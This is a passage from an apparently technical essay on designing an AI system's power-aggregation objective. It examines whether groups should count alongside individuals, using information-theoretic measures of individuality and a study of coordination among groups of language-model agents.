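$P_{\text{all}}$ handles that case better, but it weakens the protection of a person's last choice. Suppose Ana and Ben have two rooms each, and the system can take one of Ana's rooms to give Ben more. If only individuals count, no number of rooms for Ben makes up for Ana's loss. If the pair counts too, the system is indifferent when Ben would end up with eight rooms and prefers to take Ana's room when he would end up with nine. This happens because the pair's options grow with Ben's, so his gains count twice.

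Giving the pair less weight only raises the number of rooms at which this happens. With weight $w$ on the pair and full weight on each person, the system takes Ana's room once Ben can have more than $4+4/w$ rooms, which is eight at $w=1$ and 44 at $w=0.1$. Raising $\xi$ above about 1.27 restores the protection for these two people, but it also changes every other trade-off between them. Heitzig and Potham's axioms do not determine the weights, because their derivation of the formula assumes that only individuals count.

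### Measuring whether a group acts as a unit

A designer might give more weight to groups that really act together. Biologists face a similar problem with ant colonies and other collections of organisms that behave like one. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, propose finding individuals by how well they carry information from their own past into their future. If $S_n$ is the state of a candidate individual at step $n$ and $E_n$ is the state of its surroundings, two of their measures are:

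$$\text{autonomy}=\mathrm{MI}(S_{n+1};S_n)$$

$$\text{non-closure}=\mathrm{MI}(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n)$$

Autonomy is how much of the candidate agent's next state can be predicted from its current state. Non-closure is how much more can be predicted by also knowing the state of its surroundings. An algorithm can find a boundary by starting with a few variables and adding others as long as they increase autonomy and reduce non-closure. Autonomy can never fall as the boundary grows, so the algorithm has to stop when further additions no longer help.

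Krakauer and colleagues deliberately let individuality come in degrees and at several levels, so cells, organisms and societies can all qualify as individuals. They do not apply their mathematics to data, and they acknowledge that the results depend on the choice of variables and time scale.

Autonomy in this sense can be nearly the opposite of having options. Suppose three workers each spend half their days on the day shift and half on the night shift, but for different reasons:

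| Worker | Autonomy | Non-closure | Empowerment over the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must alternate between day and night | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Works whichever shift the manager picked at random the day before | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Chooses freely, and happens to choose at random | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

By this measure, the worker with no choice has the most autonomy and the worker who chooses freely has none. For the worker who follows the manager's picks, adding those picks to the system raises autonomy from 0 to 1 bit and lowers non-closure from 1 bit to 0. The algorithm would therefore put the worker's shifts and the manager's decisions inside one boundary, the same kind of merger that hid the clerk.

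#### Shared and joint information

Riedl and Rosas recommend a finer measure called partial information decomposition. It splits what two people's actions reveal about an outcome into four parts: what only the first person's action reveals, what only the second's reveals, what either action reveals alone (redundancy), and what only the two together reveal (synergy). If two workers stop at the same bell, either one's behaviour reveals whether it rang, so the information is redundant. If the outcome is whether the sum of two random digits is odd or even, neither digit alone reveals anything about it, so the information is synergistic.

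Parts can form a unit by sharing information or by having synergy, and the two criteria can give different divisions. Clustering by shared information merges the workers who follow the bell, but a test for synergy would not, because perfectly synchronized parts can provide only redundant information.

The test for synergy also has problems. Riedl and Rosas note that a full decomposition is impractical with six or more variables, and that the theory does not specify which parts, outcome, time scale or definition of redundancy to use. The definition of redundancy can change the result. Suppose Ana and Ben each have two private doors and open one at random, and the outcome records both choices. Their actions together give 2 bits of information about the outcome, and each action alone gives 1. A common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the individual amounts, which is 1 bit here.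 The remaining bit then counts as synergy, although Ana and Ben never affect each other.

#### Groups of language models

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether groups of AI agents show this kind of joint structure. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each proposed a whole number, and the total had to match a hidden target. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not communicate and did not know the group's size. If they all adjusted the same way, the total would swing from one side of the target to the other, so they needed complementary strategies.

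Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. One set explained only the task, another also gave every agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. The tests of joint structure included measures of the synergy between pairs of agents and of how much information any three agents' guesses gave about the group's next error.

The groups showed signs of synergy under all three sets of instructions. However, the guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error only when the agents were told to think about each other. Even then, three agents' guesses gave no more information than those of the most informative two, so most of the coordination was between pairs. The agents also developed more distinct roles under those instructions, but the groups' success rates did not differ significantly. Neither synergy nor redundancy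 predicted success on its own, though groups with both tended to do better. Three other large models showed similar patterns, while a smaller one mostly failed to coordinate.

The tests are much weaker evidence about any one group. In a test that compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The result was strong only when Riedl combined hundreds of groups, which an auditor assessing one committee cannot do. Tests on pairs would also miss the trio in plan J, since no pair's strings help predict the outcome. Riedl acknowledges that the pairwise tests can miss synergy among larger groups, and that the results come from a single task.

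The experiment also shows that a group can become more of a unit without any change in its members' options. Every agent could propose any whole number throughout, and a few words of instruction changed how well they coordinated. The tests did not measure how much control each agent had, and Riedl does not claim that the agents have human-like cognition. The results therefore give no reason to count a group's options instead of its members', or to count AI agents' options at all.

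Group performance is a separate matter. *Superminds Test* (2026) draws on research that found a single factor that predicts how well human groups perform across varied tasks. That factor depended more on social sensitivity and the structure of interaction than on individual ability. But a group could also perform well because one member makes every decision and the others follow.

Using any of these measures as a weight in $P_{\text{all}}$ could also reduce a person's protection when she learns to work well with someone else. Suppose Ana and Ben start to coordinate better, and the designer's measure raises the weight on the pair from 0.1 to 1. The system would previously have taken Ana's second room only if Ben could have more than 44 rooms, but now nine would be enough.
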